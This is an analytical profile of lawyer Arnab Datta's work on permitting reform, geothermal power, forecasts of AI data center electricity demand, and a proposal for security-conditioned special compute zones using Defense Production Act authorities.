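# Arnab Datta on building American AI compute and energy infrastructure

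## Datta's early work on permitting and geothermal power, 2022 to 2023

Arnab Datta is a lawyer who works on energy and infrastructure policy in the United States. Since 2024, much of his work has concerned the electricity supply of data centers for artificial intelligence (AI). Leading AI companies plan groups of linked computers that would draw five gigawatts, about as much as several large nuclear plants produce. Datta and Tim Fist, a colleague at the Institute for Progress (IFP), wrote two parts of a series called "Compute in America", which argues that the government should help such sites get power and permits quickly and should require strong security in return. Much of that plan dates from 2022 and 2023, when Datta was writing about environmental permits and geothermal energy, mainly with climate change in mind.

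Employ America's staff profile, *Arnab Datta*, lists a commerce degree from Calgary, Datta's home city, a master's in foreign service from Georgetown and a law degree from George Washington University. It also lists later work for the Senate Judiciary Committee, Senator Michael Bennet and the law firm Crowell & Moring. Employ America is a Washington research and advocacy group concerned with jobs and the wider economy, and some of Datta's earlier writing there dealt with Federal Reserve lending and health care prices. The Institute for Progress (IFP) is a think tank that works on policy for science, technology and construction. Datta was senior counsel at Employ America in 2023 and, according to Lawfare's *Arnab Datta*, is now its managing director of policy implementation and also directs infrastructure policy at IFP. The two groups declared in IFP's *Hot Rocks* (2023) that neither had ever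 taken donations from corporations with a financial interest in geothermal energy, the paper's topic. That declaration does not cover AI companies.

### Environmental review and the fear of lawsuits

Datta's permitting work centers on the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which Congress passed in 1969. It requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions before taking them, and these actions can include issuing a permit to a private developer. An agency may approve a project however much harm it would do, as long as the agency has documented that harm.

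That remark appears in *How to Stop Environmental Review from Harming the Environment*, which the Institute for Progress published in September 2022 and lists among Datta's publications. The paper describes three levels of review. A categorical exclusion covers kinds of action that agencies have already found harmless, such as buying snow blowers for an airport. Agencies issue perhaps 35,000 to 45,000 of these a year. If the effects are unclear, the agency writes an environmental assessment, and agencies write about 5,000 to 10,000 of those a year. If the effects are clearly significant, the agency must write an environmental impact statement. Agencies finish only about 100 impact statements a year, but each took 4.5 years on average when the paper came out, and construction cannot start until the statement is done.

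Opponents of a project can then sue, arguing that the agency left something out or studied it badly. According to the Congressional Research Service, a court that agrees can send the decision back to the agency, cancel the approval, or issue an injunction that stops the work. It can also grant a preliminary injunction while the case is still running. These remedies don't permanently forbid the project, but a developer whose money is tied up in an idle site may give up, and some opponents sue hoping for that. Courts ask whether the agency took a "hard look" at the effects, and decades of litigation made reviews broader and more complex before the Supreme Court addressed their scope in May 2025 (Dobkin, 2025, *NEPA Narrowed*).

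Datta argues that the threat of a lawsuit causes much of the harm in permitting, whether or not anyone sues. In *Compute in America*, a talk given in May 2025, Datta (2025) complained that debates on permitting dwell on how long reviews take and seldom on why. In his account, agencies at every level of government spend years making their paperwork "litigation-proof", and investors cannot plan around a wait of unknown length. The 2022 paper offers some evidence for this. Federal guidance says most impact statements should run to fewer than 150 pages, yet the 2018 average was 661 with appendices, and Forest Service staff told researchers that they felt pressure to include material they thought unnecessary. Adding such material may well be rational, since the Federation of American Scientists (2021) cites a review of 1,499 court cases in which longer documents survived challenge more often,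 though they also took longer to prepare.

Datta returns to the example of the Cardinal-Hickory Creek line, a 102-mile high-voltage link between Iowa and Wisconsin. Its public regulatory process began in 2014. Wisconsin approved it in September 2019 and Iowa in May 2020, according to WisPolitics, and Datta writes that three federal agencies approved it in the same two years. Conservation groups objected to the stretch that crosses a wildlife refuge on the Upper Mississippi. In January 2022 a federal court blocked construction there and found the environmental impact statement flawed, Public News Service (2022) reported. That litigation ended in July 2023, according to the federal Permitting Dashboard. The groups sued again in 2024, this time over a land exchange that let the line through the refuge, and won a preliminary injunction in March, but an appeals court overturned it, Power Technology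 reported. The utilities finished the line that year. By Datta's count, it connected nearly 200 emissions-free energy sources to the grid.

The groups finally lost in September 2025, after the line had been built. Even then, the judge expressed sympathy for their argument that the utilities had found a loophole in the refuge law, according to Bloomberg Law's *Agencies' Cardinal-Hickory Creek Transmission Line Review Upheld* (2025). So the groups had a legal point, and the case was more than simple obstruction. The court fights also fill only the second half of the decade. For the thesis to hold, fear of litigation must also explain a good part of the five or six years before the approvals, and the chronology alone cannot show that it does.

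Broader studies leave a similar gap. Lawsuits and full reviews are both rare as a share of all federal decisions. The Roosevelt Institute (2023) argued that reformers were blaming NEPA for delays in grid connection and local zoning, and pointed out that about 95% of projects get a categorical exclusion. Datta's colleagues at IFP replied in Noahpinion that this figure counts many trivial actions as "projects". They have a point, since the number of snow blower purchases is no guide to how power lines are reviewed. Delays are long for the projects that do end up in court. Liscow (2025), in *Reforming Permitting to Build Infrastructure*, reports that the median suit takes 18 months even when the opponents lose. Chiappa found that the most contentious suits of 2013 to 2022 held up clean energy projects by just under four years on average, though this figure describes the worst cases, not a typical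 one.

Eighteen months is still much less than the 4.5 years an average impact statement takes. Datta would attribute much of the difference to defensive paperwork, but understaffing also slows agencies, and page counts don't show how much each contributes. The 2022 paper itself mentions a Florida bridge, wrecked by a hurricane in 2004, whose replacement waited months for a mere categorical exclusion because the Coast Guard had a backlog. The Niskanen Center's *Evidence-based recommendations for overcoming barriers to federal transmission permitting* puts agency coordination and capacity first among its remedies. For transmission lines, *A closer look at the role of litigation and opposition* (Baranoff and Norris, 2024) also points to opposition outside the courts and to market conditions.

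Courts disagreed on whether NEPA applied to rules protecting the habitat of endangered species, so some rules went through NEPA analysis and others did not. Researchers at the University of Utah College of Law compared the two groups and found that the rules with the analysis were finished more than three months sooner. A habitat rule is very different from a 102-mile power line, but the finding is evidence against the idea that review always adds time. The thesis looks strongest for large, contested projects. How much of a review is defensive remains a guess, and Bennon and Wilson (2023), in *NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects*, saw a considerable gap in the research on NEPA's effects after five decades of experience.

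### Two proposals to Congress

The 2022 paper appeared just after Congress passed the Inflation Reduction Act, which included large subsidies for clean energy, and while the Senate was negotiating a permitting deal. It sorts the burdens of NEPA into money, time and uncertainty, and ranks uncertainty as the worst. It also argues that NEPA now protects the fossil fuel industry, which has had decades to secure exemptions. Offshore wind was the starkest case, with 42 megawatts in operation and 18,581 stuck in permitting.

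IFP's first proposal was to give geothermal exploration the same categorical exclusion that oil and gas exploration already had, and to have the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approve power lines by the same standard it uses for gas pipelines. IFP also asked for better data on reviews and for "energy security corridors", regions where energy projects would skip the longer reviews and states would get federal money for speeding up their own permits. Datta and Fist's special compute zones of 2025 resemble these corridors.

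IFP's most far-reaching proposals were to bar injunctions more than two years after a review began, and to allow lawsuits only from people who had filed a detailed comment during the review. The first limit is far harsher than it sounds. By the paper's own figures, an average impact statement takes 4.5 years, so for an average review the two years would run out long before there was an approval to challenge.

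Institute for Progress' *A Grand Bargain for Permitting Reform* (2023) softened this. By then Congress had set a two-year limit for writing impact statements, so the paper suggested a three-year limit on injunctions, which would leave a year for the courts. Alternatively, the limit could run from the agency's decision and last, for example, six months. The three-year version works only if agencies meet their deadline, and the 2022 paper had warned that deadlines could backfire because a hurried review is easier to challenge in court. The later paper also puts the average impact statement at 1,703 pages, more than twice the 2022 paper's figure, without explaining the difference.

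Under the bargain, Republicans would get the limits on lawsuits, and Democrats would get more transmission between regions, which wind and solar power need. A federal rule would require each region to be able to exchange a minimum amount of power with its neighbors, which bills at the time set at 30%. Some Republicans feared that FERC would override states and utilities and that conservative states would pay for other states' renewable energy, so states and utilities would still choose which lines to build and where. Democrats who worried about losing a way to fight fossil fuel projects would keep it, but for a limited time. IFP has since turned to what courts may order when they find a mistake in a review. Its *Breaking the NEPA Litigation Doom Loop*, from February 2026, suggests that courts should normally send the review back for repair without cancelling the approval.

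### Geothermal power and the lesson of shale

Datta tried these ideas on geothermal energy. A conventional geothermal plant needs hot rock, water and natural cracks for the water to flow through, and few places have all three. Next-generation methods need mainly the heat. In an enhanced system, drillers sink wells into hot, dry rock and fracture it with high-pressure fluid, as in fracking for gas. Water pumped down one well picks up heat in the cracks and returns through another to drive a turbine. An advanced, or closed-loop, system circulates fluid through sealed pipes and needs no fractured rock (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Both kinds run day and night. C2ES's *Drilling Down* puts the technical potential in the United States at 3,400 to 5,500 gigawatts, compared with about 1,300 gigawatts of total generating capacity in 2024.

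The "Hot Rocks" series, which Employ America and IFP published together in late 2023, is about how to get companies to invest in geothermal power. Its model was the shale boom, in which fracking made the United States the world's largest oil and gas producer. In *Hot Rocks Part Two*, Datta and Skanda Amarnath (2023), Employ America's executive director, credit four kinds of policy for the boom. They start with the hurdle rate, the lowest return a firm will accept before it invests. Firms set it high when they face risks they cannot quantify, and policy can lower it.

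The government first shared the cost of research and drilling. Under a program that began in 1976, the Energy Department helped pay for 35 shale gas wells drilled by Mitchell Energy, the company that later made fracking profitable. The government then offered price support and tax credits. A 1978 law let gas from shale and other difficult sources sell above the federal price ceiling, and a tax credit created in 1980 paid producers for each unit of such gas. The credit shrank when oil prices were high, so it worked rather like a price floor. Congress eased permitting in 2005 with a categorical exclusion for some oil and gas drilling. The last policy was cheap credit after the 2008 financial crisis. The number of rigs drilling for oil rose from 179 in June 2009 to 1,432 in October 2012.

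The evidence is uneven, as the version published by the Institute for Progress acknowledges. The tax credit has the best record, with production of unconventional gas more than doubling over two decades. Cheap credit was the result of luck, not energy policy, and it coincided with oil at over $100 a barrel. Part Two concedes that the 2005 permitting exclusion, the policy closest to Datta's other work, may not have shaped the boom much, since most shale drilling took place away from federal land. The series introduction had claimed that the revolution "only happened because" of several factors, including a permissive regulatory environment, which is a stronger claim than Part Two supports.

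They argue that geothermal is different because the best shallow heat lies under federal land in the West, where NEPA applies. An environmental assessment for exploration took 337 days on average, compared with 88 for a categorical exclusion. The Institute for Progress' *Barriers to Next-Gen Geothermal* (2023), the third part of the series, adds that developers have to raise money early but cannot show investors a final plan until years into permitting. The series ended with a call for the categorical exclusion and for federal grants to demonstration projects.

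In early 2025 Datta applied all this to AI. Datta said in ChinaTalk's *Energy*, an interview, that three wells yield about 10 megawatts, so a five-gigawatt site would need 500 such sets, or 1,500 wells, and that American shale drillers had drilled that many in a single year on several occasions. The arithmetic is right, but it holds only if every set delivers its full 10 megawatts and keeps doing so as the rock cools. At 7 megawatts a set, the site would need more than 2,100 wells. The estimate also leaves out the power plants, permits and grid connections, and it depends on crews being able to drill hot granite about as readily as shale. Datta did add the condition "if we can perfect the technology."

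The interviewer, Jordan Schneider, doubted that a few demonstration projects could grow into this within three years. Fist replied that geothermal was one bet among several, with natural gas coming first. Ben Della Rocca, who had led the Biden White House's work on AI infrastructure, did not expect enhanced geothermal plants until after 2028. At a test site in Utah, engineers have pumped cold water down one well and brought it up hot from another, but MIT's *Geothermal energy turns red hot* describes cost, repeatability and scale as the harder remaining problems. The largest project Datta could cite was a plant of about 400 megawatts that the company Fervo was then building. By Datta's ratio, it needs about 120 wells, and a five-gigawatt site would take more than twelve plants of that size.

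## The case for building frontier AI clusters in the United States, October 2024

Datta hoped geothermal wells could supply five gigawatts, a figure that came from a forecast of how large AI clusters would grow. IFP opened the "Compute in America" series in June 2024 with an overview that named three goals: to build AI computing infrastructure in the United States, to develop new energy technologies to power it, and to improve security so that rivals cannot steal the results. Brian Potter, who writes about construction at IFP, covered the engineering of data centers that same month. Datta and Fist then published a diagnosis in October 2024 and a policy plan in February 2025.

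Potter's part, *How to Build an AI Data Center* (Institute for Progress, 2024), explains why electricity became a problem only recently. Engineers measure a data center's efficiency by dividing its total power by the power its computers use. The closer the ratio is to 1, the less power goes to cooling and other equipment. The average for large centers fell from about 2.5 in 2007 to a little over 1.5, and Google and Meta got close to 1.1. Such gains helped keep American data centers' electricity use flat for ten years while internet traffic grew more than twentyfold. A site that already uses only a tenth of its power for cooling and other equipment cannot save much more there. AI computers also draw far more power per cabinet, 120 kilowatts for one Nvidia design compared with 5 to 10 in an ordinary center. Potter was unsure how far total consumption would rise, but expected an outcome between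 the skeptics' forecasts and the alarming ones.

### From training runs to five gigawatts

Fist and Datta's October report for the Institute for Progress starts with the growth in computation used to train the largest AI models, which had increased roughly fivefold a year for about 15 years. Developers can increase training computation by building a bigger cluster, running it for longer, or keeping its chips busier. OpenAI did all three between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Training computation rose about 70-fold while the cluster became only about six times as powerful, because the run lasted 95 days instead of 15 and used 33% of the chips' theoretical capacity instead of 20%.

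There isn't much left to gain from longer runs and fuller use of the chips. Perfect use, which is close to impossible, would give a factor of 2.5. Runs longer than about 14 months aren't worthwhile, because a developer would do better to start later with better hardware and software. A 14-month run would be 4.4 times as long as GPT-4's. Together, the two gains give a factor of 11. Compute that grows fivefold a year reaches that in 18 months, after which clusters have to get bigger.

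GPT-4 reportedly needed 25,000 chips and 30 megawatts. Press reports described a Microsoft and OpenAI plan for a supercomputer of up to 5 gigawatts as early as 2028. Fist and Datta judged that plans of this size fit the compute trend for 2030. They expected such a cluster to hold a million or more AI chips, probably spread across several campuses, since few places can deliver that much power to one site.

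The chip count and the power figure don't match very well. A million chips drawing 5 GW would need 5 kilowatts each, but the report's appendix gives about 1.3 kilowatts for a current Nvidia chip, including its share of the server and cooling. A 5 GW cluster would therefore need either several million chips or chips that each draw much more power. The power figure has held up better. The research group Epoch AI, working with the Electric Power Research Institute, concluded in August 2025 that the largest training runs of 2030 would likely draw 4 to 16 GW.

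### The forecast of 130 GW

Fist and Datta also estimated that power demand from all the world's AI data centers could grow by more than 130 GW between 2024 and 2030. Their method, in the appendix to the Institute for Progress report, is simple enough to redo:

- Manufacturers shipped about 4.8 million AI chips in 2023, of which roughly four fifths were general AI processors (GPUs) and the rest Google's own chips. Production then grows 50% a year.
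- A quarter of all chips retire each year.
- A GPU draws 1,020 watts on average with its share of the server, and a Google chip 277 watts. The mix averages about 870 watts.
- Cooling and other overheads add 30%, which brings the figure to about 1.13 kilowatts per chip.

If the retirements apply to each year's new chips as well as the old ones, about 8 million chips are running at the end of 2024, drawing roughly 9 GW, and about 122 million at the end of 2030, drawing roughly 139 GW. The difference is the published 130 GW.

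However, the headline number assumes that factories will make about 82 million chips in 2030, the result of 50% annual growth. The report's main text gives 40 million, which would require growth of about 35% a year and, by the same method, imply about 67 GW of new demand. The headline number therefore depends heavily on the 50% growth rate, which Fist and Datta took from a forecast by the chipmaker TSMC.

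They also gave lower figures than the 130 GW estimate. More efficient cooling would reduce it to 105 GW. Data from the research firm SemiAnalysis implied 90 GW by 2028, or 78 GW with the same cooling savings, and Goldman Sachs expected only about 20 GW by 2030. Goldman Sachs' later *Bridging the Gap* is much closer to the other estimates, giving 100 GW of added AI demand worldwide by 2030.

Fist and Datta compared these numbers with the 30 GW of growth forecast for American electricity generation, and concluded that on the current path most new AI capacity would have to go abroad. Not all of their estimates support this. They compared global demand with American supply, which can show only that the United States could not host all the new capacity. If it hosted three quarters, it would need about 98 GW under the highest estimate, more than three times the forecast growth, but only 15 GW under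 Goldman's original estimate, or half the forecast growth.

The 30 GW is also a weak benchmark. It comes from the US Energy Information Administration's outlook for 2021, made before the AI boom and after many years of nearly flat demand. As Potter had explained, utilities build when they see lasting growth in demand, so a forecast from a flat period is a poor guide to how much they could build for customers willing to pay. The comparison is still useful as a warning that the old plans would not be enough.

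### Why the chips have to run all day

Much of the energy argument rests on a cost comparison in the Institute for Progress's February report. A data center built around Nvidia's H100 chip cost about $45,000 per chip, or $11,250 a year over a four-year working life. Electricity costs $552 a year per chip, if the chip and its overheads draw 700 watts on average and power costs 9 cents a kilowatt-hour. The October appendix assumes nearly twice that draw, which would raise the bill to about $1,050, but the data center would still cost more than ten times as much as its power.

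An owner therefore loses far more from an idle chip than from an expensive power contract. Leaving a chip idle for a month wastes about $940 of capital, while doubling the price of its electricity for a year adds $552. A data center that ran only when the sun shone would leave most of its investment unused, so Fist and Datta want firm power. Because the chips cost so much more than their electricity, AI companies can afford firm power that would look too expensive to almost anyone else, including solar power with many batteries.

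### Choosing a power source

New transmission lines take ten years on average, and more than 70% of the projects waiting for a grid connection eventually drop out. Fist and Datta therefore favored behind-the-meter generation. They ruled out hydropower as too slow and too small, and fusion as too distant. They saw next-generation geothermal as promising but unproven at scale. The table lists the other options.

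| Source | Speed | Cost and scale | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural gas | Three years for a large, efficient plant; small modular units come sooner | Proven, with cheap American fuel, but turbines are scarce | The plant outlives its use; emissions |
| Existing reactors | Soon, by contract or restart | Few plants have output to spare; Microsoft agreed to pay above the market price for 20 years | Other customers may pay more |
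| New large reactors | About 2030 at best | Vogtle, the latest American project, ran $17 billion over budget | Long delays |
| Small modular reactors | Around 2030 or later | No American plant yet; little fuel and forging capacity | Early projects fail |
| Retiring coal plants | At once, if they stay open | 74 plants, 35 GW in total | Heavy pollution |
| Solar with batteries | Quick to build | Costs are falling fast | Needs land and a lot of storage |

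Gas was their main near-term answer, though Datta warned in ChinaTalk that it did not make the problem easy. Turbines were hard to get. The February report, citing a social media post and interviews with two industry experts, describes GE Vernova, the largest manufacturer, as reportedly sold out beyond 2030. Even if that date was wrong, a company without a place in the queue could not count on finishing a build in three years.

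Datta also worried that a gas plant could become a stranded asset, one that stops earning before it has paid for itself. AI chips last about four years, but a gas plant takes up to 20 years to pay off. Each time the owner replaces the chips, it can stay with the gas plant or move to a site with cheaper power. The money already spent on the plant is gone either way, so the owner compares the cost of more gas with the full cost of a new power source. In the same ChinaTalk interview, Fist expected gas to be obsolete within about ten years.

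Given the cost of chips, this is less alarming for a large AI company, which could write off a power plant early without much changing the cost of its computing. An independent power producer or its bank has no such protection, which is one reason the February plan covers finance at such length.

Nuclear power is clean and runs day and night, but buying the output of an existing reactor mostly moves electricity from one customer to another, unless the deal restarts a closed plant, as with Microsoft's deal at Three Mile Island. The first small modular reactors in Russia and China took 11 and 9 years to build. Despite $1.4 billion of government support, the first American project collapsed in 2023 after its costs rose. Della Rocca, the former White House official, also thought nuclear would come too late for the 2020s.

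The coal plants already have grid connections, which may be worth more than their boilers. But the plants average under half a gigawatt each, so a 5 GW cluster would need about ten of them, and they are scattered around the country.

Fist and Datta changed their minds somewhat about solar power. In October they called solar and wind mostly unsuitable because their supply is intermittent. By February they accepted that solar with enough battery storage could provide round-the-clock power, and they counted cheaper solar and batteries among the threats to a new gas plant. If solar and batteries may undercut gas within the plant's lifetime, some companies should probably start with solar and batteries.

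### The case for building at home

Data centers that answer users' requests work best near those users, so many of them will be abroad whatever the US government does. Training can happen almost anywhere with enough land, power and chips, and Fist and Datta want it to happen in the United States. In their October report for the Institute for Progress, they argue that the companies with access to the largest clusters will capture much of AI's economic value, that the government can better oversee powerful models trained at home, and that American sites are harder to steal from.

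They point out that American companies had developed about 70% of the models that set a new record for training compute since 2020. This shows that American firms lead, but it isn't direct evidence of where the clusters are, because a company can train a model in another country.

Theft is a concern because training a model is very expensive, while running a stolen copy is relatively cheap. Researchers at RAND, a policy institute, set out five security levels in May 2024. Level 1 stops amateurs with up to $1,000 to spend. Level 4 stops routine operations by the most capable state attackers, and level 5 might withstand an operation on which they spend up to $1 billion. Fist and Datta called level 4 an ambitious but likely attainable goal for the next clusters. They thought companies would underinvest in security without government help and pressure, because a firm that spends heavily on it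 falls behind its rivals.

Most of the security failures Fist and Datta cite involve American companies. A hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages in 2023 and took details of its technology. Prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with taking trade secrets for two Chinese firms. A Chinese group obtained a key to Microsoft's systems and used it to read senior officials' email. Being in the United States didn't protect these companies, and Fist and Datta accept that building at home achieves little without better security.

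Building clusters in allied countries would bring most of the same economic benefits. An American company that owns a cluster in Canada still has access to it and earns the profits, although the construction jobs and tax revenue go to Canada. Oversight is harder at a distance, but American law still binds the company, and export controls on chips give Washington leverage over the site. Preventing theft is the strongest argument for building in the United States. Clusters abroad can also have isolated networks, vetted staff and secure hardware, but American intelligence agencies can act more freely on their own territory. A close intelligence partner such as Britain could make up for much of that difference, but a Gulf state probably could not.

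The case against moving frontier training abroad is fairly strong for the Gulf but weak for Canada or Britain. In practice, though, the allies had little to offer. The Carnegie Endowment wrote in June 2026 that Europe's large, publicly reported AI data centers together appeared to have less computing power than the cluster Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana.

### The forecasts in late 2026, and whether power is the limit

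Clusters have grown about as fast as Fist and Datta expected, or faster. In August 2024 the largest site, Google's in Nebraska, had computing power equivalent to about 80,000 H100 chips, by Epoch AI's count, and by June 2025 New Carlisle had the equivalent of 300,000. The record for power capacity at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. If a site with 100,000 chips drew about 130 MW in September 2024, that pace would take the record past 5 GW in early 2029. Much still has to be built. In April 2026 OpenAI's Stargate program had only 0.3 GW running in Texas, while Epoch AI projected more than 9 GW across all its American sites by 2029.

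Total demand is harder to judge, and Fist and Datta's headline figure of 130 GW could turn out too high or too low. Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW, while the October 2024 method gives about 16 GW for that date. Part of the gap arises because Epoch AI uses each chip's rated power and a larger allowance for other equipment. The International Energy Agency (IEA) is more cautious about future growth. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) reported the agency's November 2026 projection that data centers' electricity use could double by 2030, from about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 1,000. That increase equals about 59 GW of constant load. AI accounts for three quarters of it, or 44 GW, which is about a third of Fist and Datta's headline figure, over a period one year shorter. However, Epoch AI reports that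 data centers' power needs have recently been doubling roughly every year. If AI's 30 GW kept doubling at that rate, it would pass Fist and Datta's 2030 total in 2028.

Fist and Datta's prediction that most new capacity would go abroad has been less accurate. The Carnegie Endowment reported that almost three quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States in May 2025, but it called the lead fragile because grid capacity, permitting rules and political opposition were becoming tighter constraints. The prediction was conditional on slow growth in power generation, so the outcome may be partly because companies found power they hadn't counted on.

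Researchers disagree about whether power was ever the main limit. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, sided with Fist and Datta in March 2025. Its paper *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* describes electricity as the tightest constraint on American computing and ranks options by "speed-to-power", or how soon a site can start drawing electricity. Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI argued in December 2025 that almost everyone was overrating the problem. Fist and Datta's own chip calculation supports Epoch AI here, because a buyer for whom the price of electricity matters little can pay for sources that others would reject.

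China also supports Epoch AI's side, because its plentiful electricity has not made up for a shortage of good chips. Fist and Datta noted that China had added about 50 GW of generation a year since 2010, ten times the rate they forecast for the United States. Yet Huawei's large data center in Inner Mongolia has only 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

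Money doesn't remove every delay. Works in Progress, a magazine, argues that the United States has enough energy but is slow to connect projects to the grid, with waits that have grown from under 20 months to 55. The IEA still listed slow connections and scarce power equipment among the limits on growth in November 2026. Developers can avoid the queue by using their own generators, or split a training run among distant sites, as Nvidia did in a test between two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* predicts that they will build multi-gigawatt sites before they rely on splitting. Some of the largest sites have gone from empty land to operation in under two years, which is hard to reconcile with a national shortage of power. Connection delays and scarce turbines are a narrower problem than the one in the October report, but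 one that government can help address.

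## The special compute zones proposal, February 2025

Government can ease connection delays, slow permits and turbine shortages, and Datta and Fist wanted it to ask for stronger security in return. In October they had argued that competition leads companies to underinvest in security. On the Lawfare podcast *Tim Fist and Arnab Datta on the Race to Build AI Infrastructure* (Frazier, Fist and colleagues, 2025), Fist said he expected every company to accept weaker security if strong security meant falling six months behind. A stolen model could harm people far beyond the company that lost it, so the public has an interest in security that the companies don't fully share.

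The February report from the Institute for Progress proposes that the government speed up permits and help finance power plants inside special compute zones, and in return require companies to protect their models. Companies could then get power sooner by having good security. Datta made the same case on his own in the May 2025 talk, calling energy policy "the opportunity".

A zone would host clusters of at least 5 GW, about 50 times as large as the biggest in early 2025, and the zones together might reach tens or hundreds of gigawatts. Because training can happen almost anywhere, the government could pick places where building is easiest. The report suggests federal land, where local authorities have little control, along with nuclear sites, retiring coal plants and areas with good geothermal heat. rebuilding.tech's *Establishing Special Compute Zones*, a shorter version that Fist signed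 alone, explains that the plan needs zones because concentrating on a few regions reduces the number of parties that must agree and lets projects share the cost of electrical infrastructure. One model was the Hanford site in Washington State, which once made plutonium for weapons. The Energy Department leases part of it to a utility group that runs a nuclear plant there, and Amazon reportedly planned small reactors nearby.

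The report asks the president to do five things:

1. Appoint an "AI data center czar" to coordinate the agencies.
2. Review federal land and existing energy sites to find places for the zones.
3. Use the Defense Production Act (DPA) to speed up permits and obtain scarce equipment.
4. Create categorical exclusions from NEPA so that federal loans can pay out earlier.
5. Start new programs to protect AI data centers from theft and sabotage.

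None of these requires a new law, according to Datta and Fist's reading of existing law. Datta told ChinaTalk that executive action has limits and that Congress would still have to fix permitting.

### The Biden order and its gaps

Some of this was already in an order on AI infrastructure that Della Rocca had developed and President Biden had signed on January 14, 2025, six days before leaving office. *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025) directed the Defense and Energy departments to look for at least three sites each on their own land by the end of February, choose companies by the end of June, and aim to issue every construction permit by the end of the year. The sites were supposed to reach full capacity by the end of 2027. The companies would pay for everything, including the agencies' environmental reviews.

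Datta and Fist criticized the order for offering federal land without a comprehensive plan for the NEPA reviews that building there triggers, and without any tool for the turbine shortage. Their criticism somewhat undersells the order. It assigned staff to the reviews, called for one broad study of data centers' effects that later reviews could reuse, and gave agencies 120 days to propose new categorical exclusions. It also let the Energy Department buy and resell transformers so that manufacturers could count on some demand. But none of these steps would stop lawsuits, which Datta worries about most, or increase the supply of turbines.

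The second gap was the rule on clean power. Companies had to obtain new clean generation that matched the data center's use hour by hour, and a gas plant qualified only if it captured at least 90% of its carbon dioxide. Fist said nobody could build carbon capture in time. Datta and Fist wanted to allow ordinary gas plants, and they were probably right that clean sources alone would miss the 2027 date. But they estimated that a large, efficient gas plant takes three years, so a company that broke ground in January 2026, as the order intended, would also have missed the date unless it used smaller units.

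Datta and Fist also thought the order's security terms were too weak. The order required companies to follow standards that the Commerce Department would select, report who was funding them, and cooperate with government researchers on evaluating their models. The Defense Department had a year to write stricter rules for hardware, which had to include the high-impact level of FedRAMP, the federal standard for cloud services. That level is also on Datta and Fist's list. Their plan goes further mainly in what the government would do to help. President Trump revoked the order in July 2025, according to a note in the United States Code (*15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*).

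### The legal tools

Datta and Fist rely mainly on the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law, to get past permits and shortages. Their argument rests partly on the plain text of the statutes and partly on their own interpretation.

| Tool | What the law plainly allows | What Datta and Fist read into it |
|---|---|---|
| DPA Title I | The president can put defense-related orders ahead of others | Turbines, transformers and switchgear for AI data centers count as defense-related |
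| DPA Title III | The government can lend, or guarantee loans, to expand production essential to national defense | Power for AI clusters qualifies |
| The "without regard" clause in Title III | Such loans can go ahead despite the "limitations of existing law", with one exception for spending law | Agencies might waive NEPA and override state and local rules |
| NEPA emergency procedures | Agencies can arrange a different form of review with the White House Council on Environmental Quality | The AI buildout is urgent enough to qualify |
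| Endangered Species Act, section 7(j) | The defense secretary can secure an exemption by finding that national security requires it | AI data centers meet that test |

Title I is the firmest of these. Once the government rates an order, the supplier must fill it before its commercial orders, and the priority extends to parts and materials such as the special steel in transformer cores. The DPA's definition of national defense mentions energy production, which helps Datta and Fist's case. But prioritizing an order doesn't increase the supply of turbines. If manufacturers have sold everything they can make until 2030, each turbine for an AI company would otherwise have gone to another buyer, perhaps a utility that serves households.

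Schneider, the ChinaTalk interviewer, asked what would stop a president from letting a friend who builds AI data centers take all the gas turbines first. Datta answered that a president needs political buy-in even when the legal authority looks unassailable. Both the Biden and Trump administrations treated AI infrastructure as a security matter, and the DPA was due for renewal, which is usually bipartisan. Congress could fund AI energy projects and attach safeguards, which Democrats could demand in return for their support. Republicans also had reason to want limits, because they had disliked Biden's use of the DPA for heat pumps.

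This is a sensible answer, but it depends on Congress. Della Rocca suggested lawsuits as another check, but the ones Della Rocca described arise under NEPA and other permitting laws, and Datta doubts that Title I orders trigger NEPA. In December 2025 Congress moved the DPA's expiry date from January 30 to September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). A separate bill would extend most of the law for five years and change parts of it, as the Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* explains.

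Funding continued after the September date. In October the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) announced up to $150 million of Title III funds for oil refineries. Two weeks later, Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reported that the latest payment was for a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York. These are grants, not places in a turbine queue, but they make Schneider's question look less hypothetical. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argues that presidents of both parties have used the law to subsidize industries they favor.

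#### How far "without regard" reaches

The boldest legal argument concerns Title III. The United States Code's *Expansion of Productive Capacity and Supply* (2023) sets fairly tight conditions on Title III loans. Congress must appropriate the money in advance and cap the total. The president must usually notify Congress and wait 30 days before total lending for one shortage exceeds $50 million. The borrower must also be unable to get the money privately on reasonable terms. Microsoft or Google would find that hard to claim, but a small reactor company might be able to.

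In the same list of conditions, the statute lets the government make these loans "without regard to the limitations of existing law", except for laws that stop officials from spending money Congress hasn't appropriated. Datta and Fist suggest that this clause might let agencies waive parts of NEPA for the most important projects and let the federal government override local zoning and state environmental rules. In support, they cite a 2022 Roosevelt Institute paper that proposed using the DPA to speed up clean energy and give workers more power.

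The clause mentions neither NEPA nor the states. The argument about NEPA is the stronger of the two, because NEPA applies to an agency's own decisions, including loans. Zoning rules restrict the company that builds the plant, and it's hard to see how a clause about making loans would exempt the borrower from them. It's also not clear that the clause would cover other federal decisions that trigger NEPA, such as leasing the land or licensing a reactor. Datta and Fist acknowledge that waiving NEPA would break with practice, since DPA projects have so far gone through NEPA reviews, which federal regulations require.

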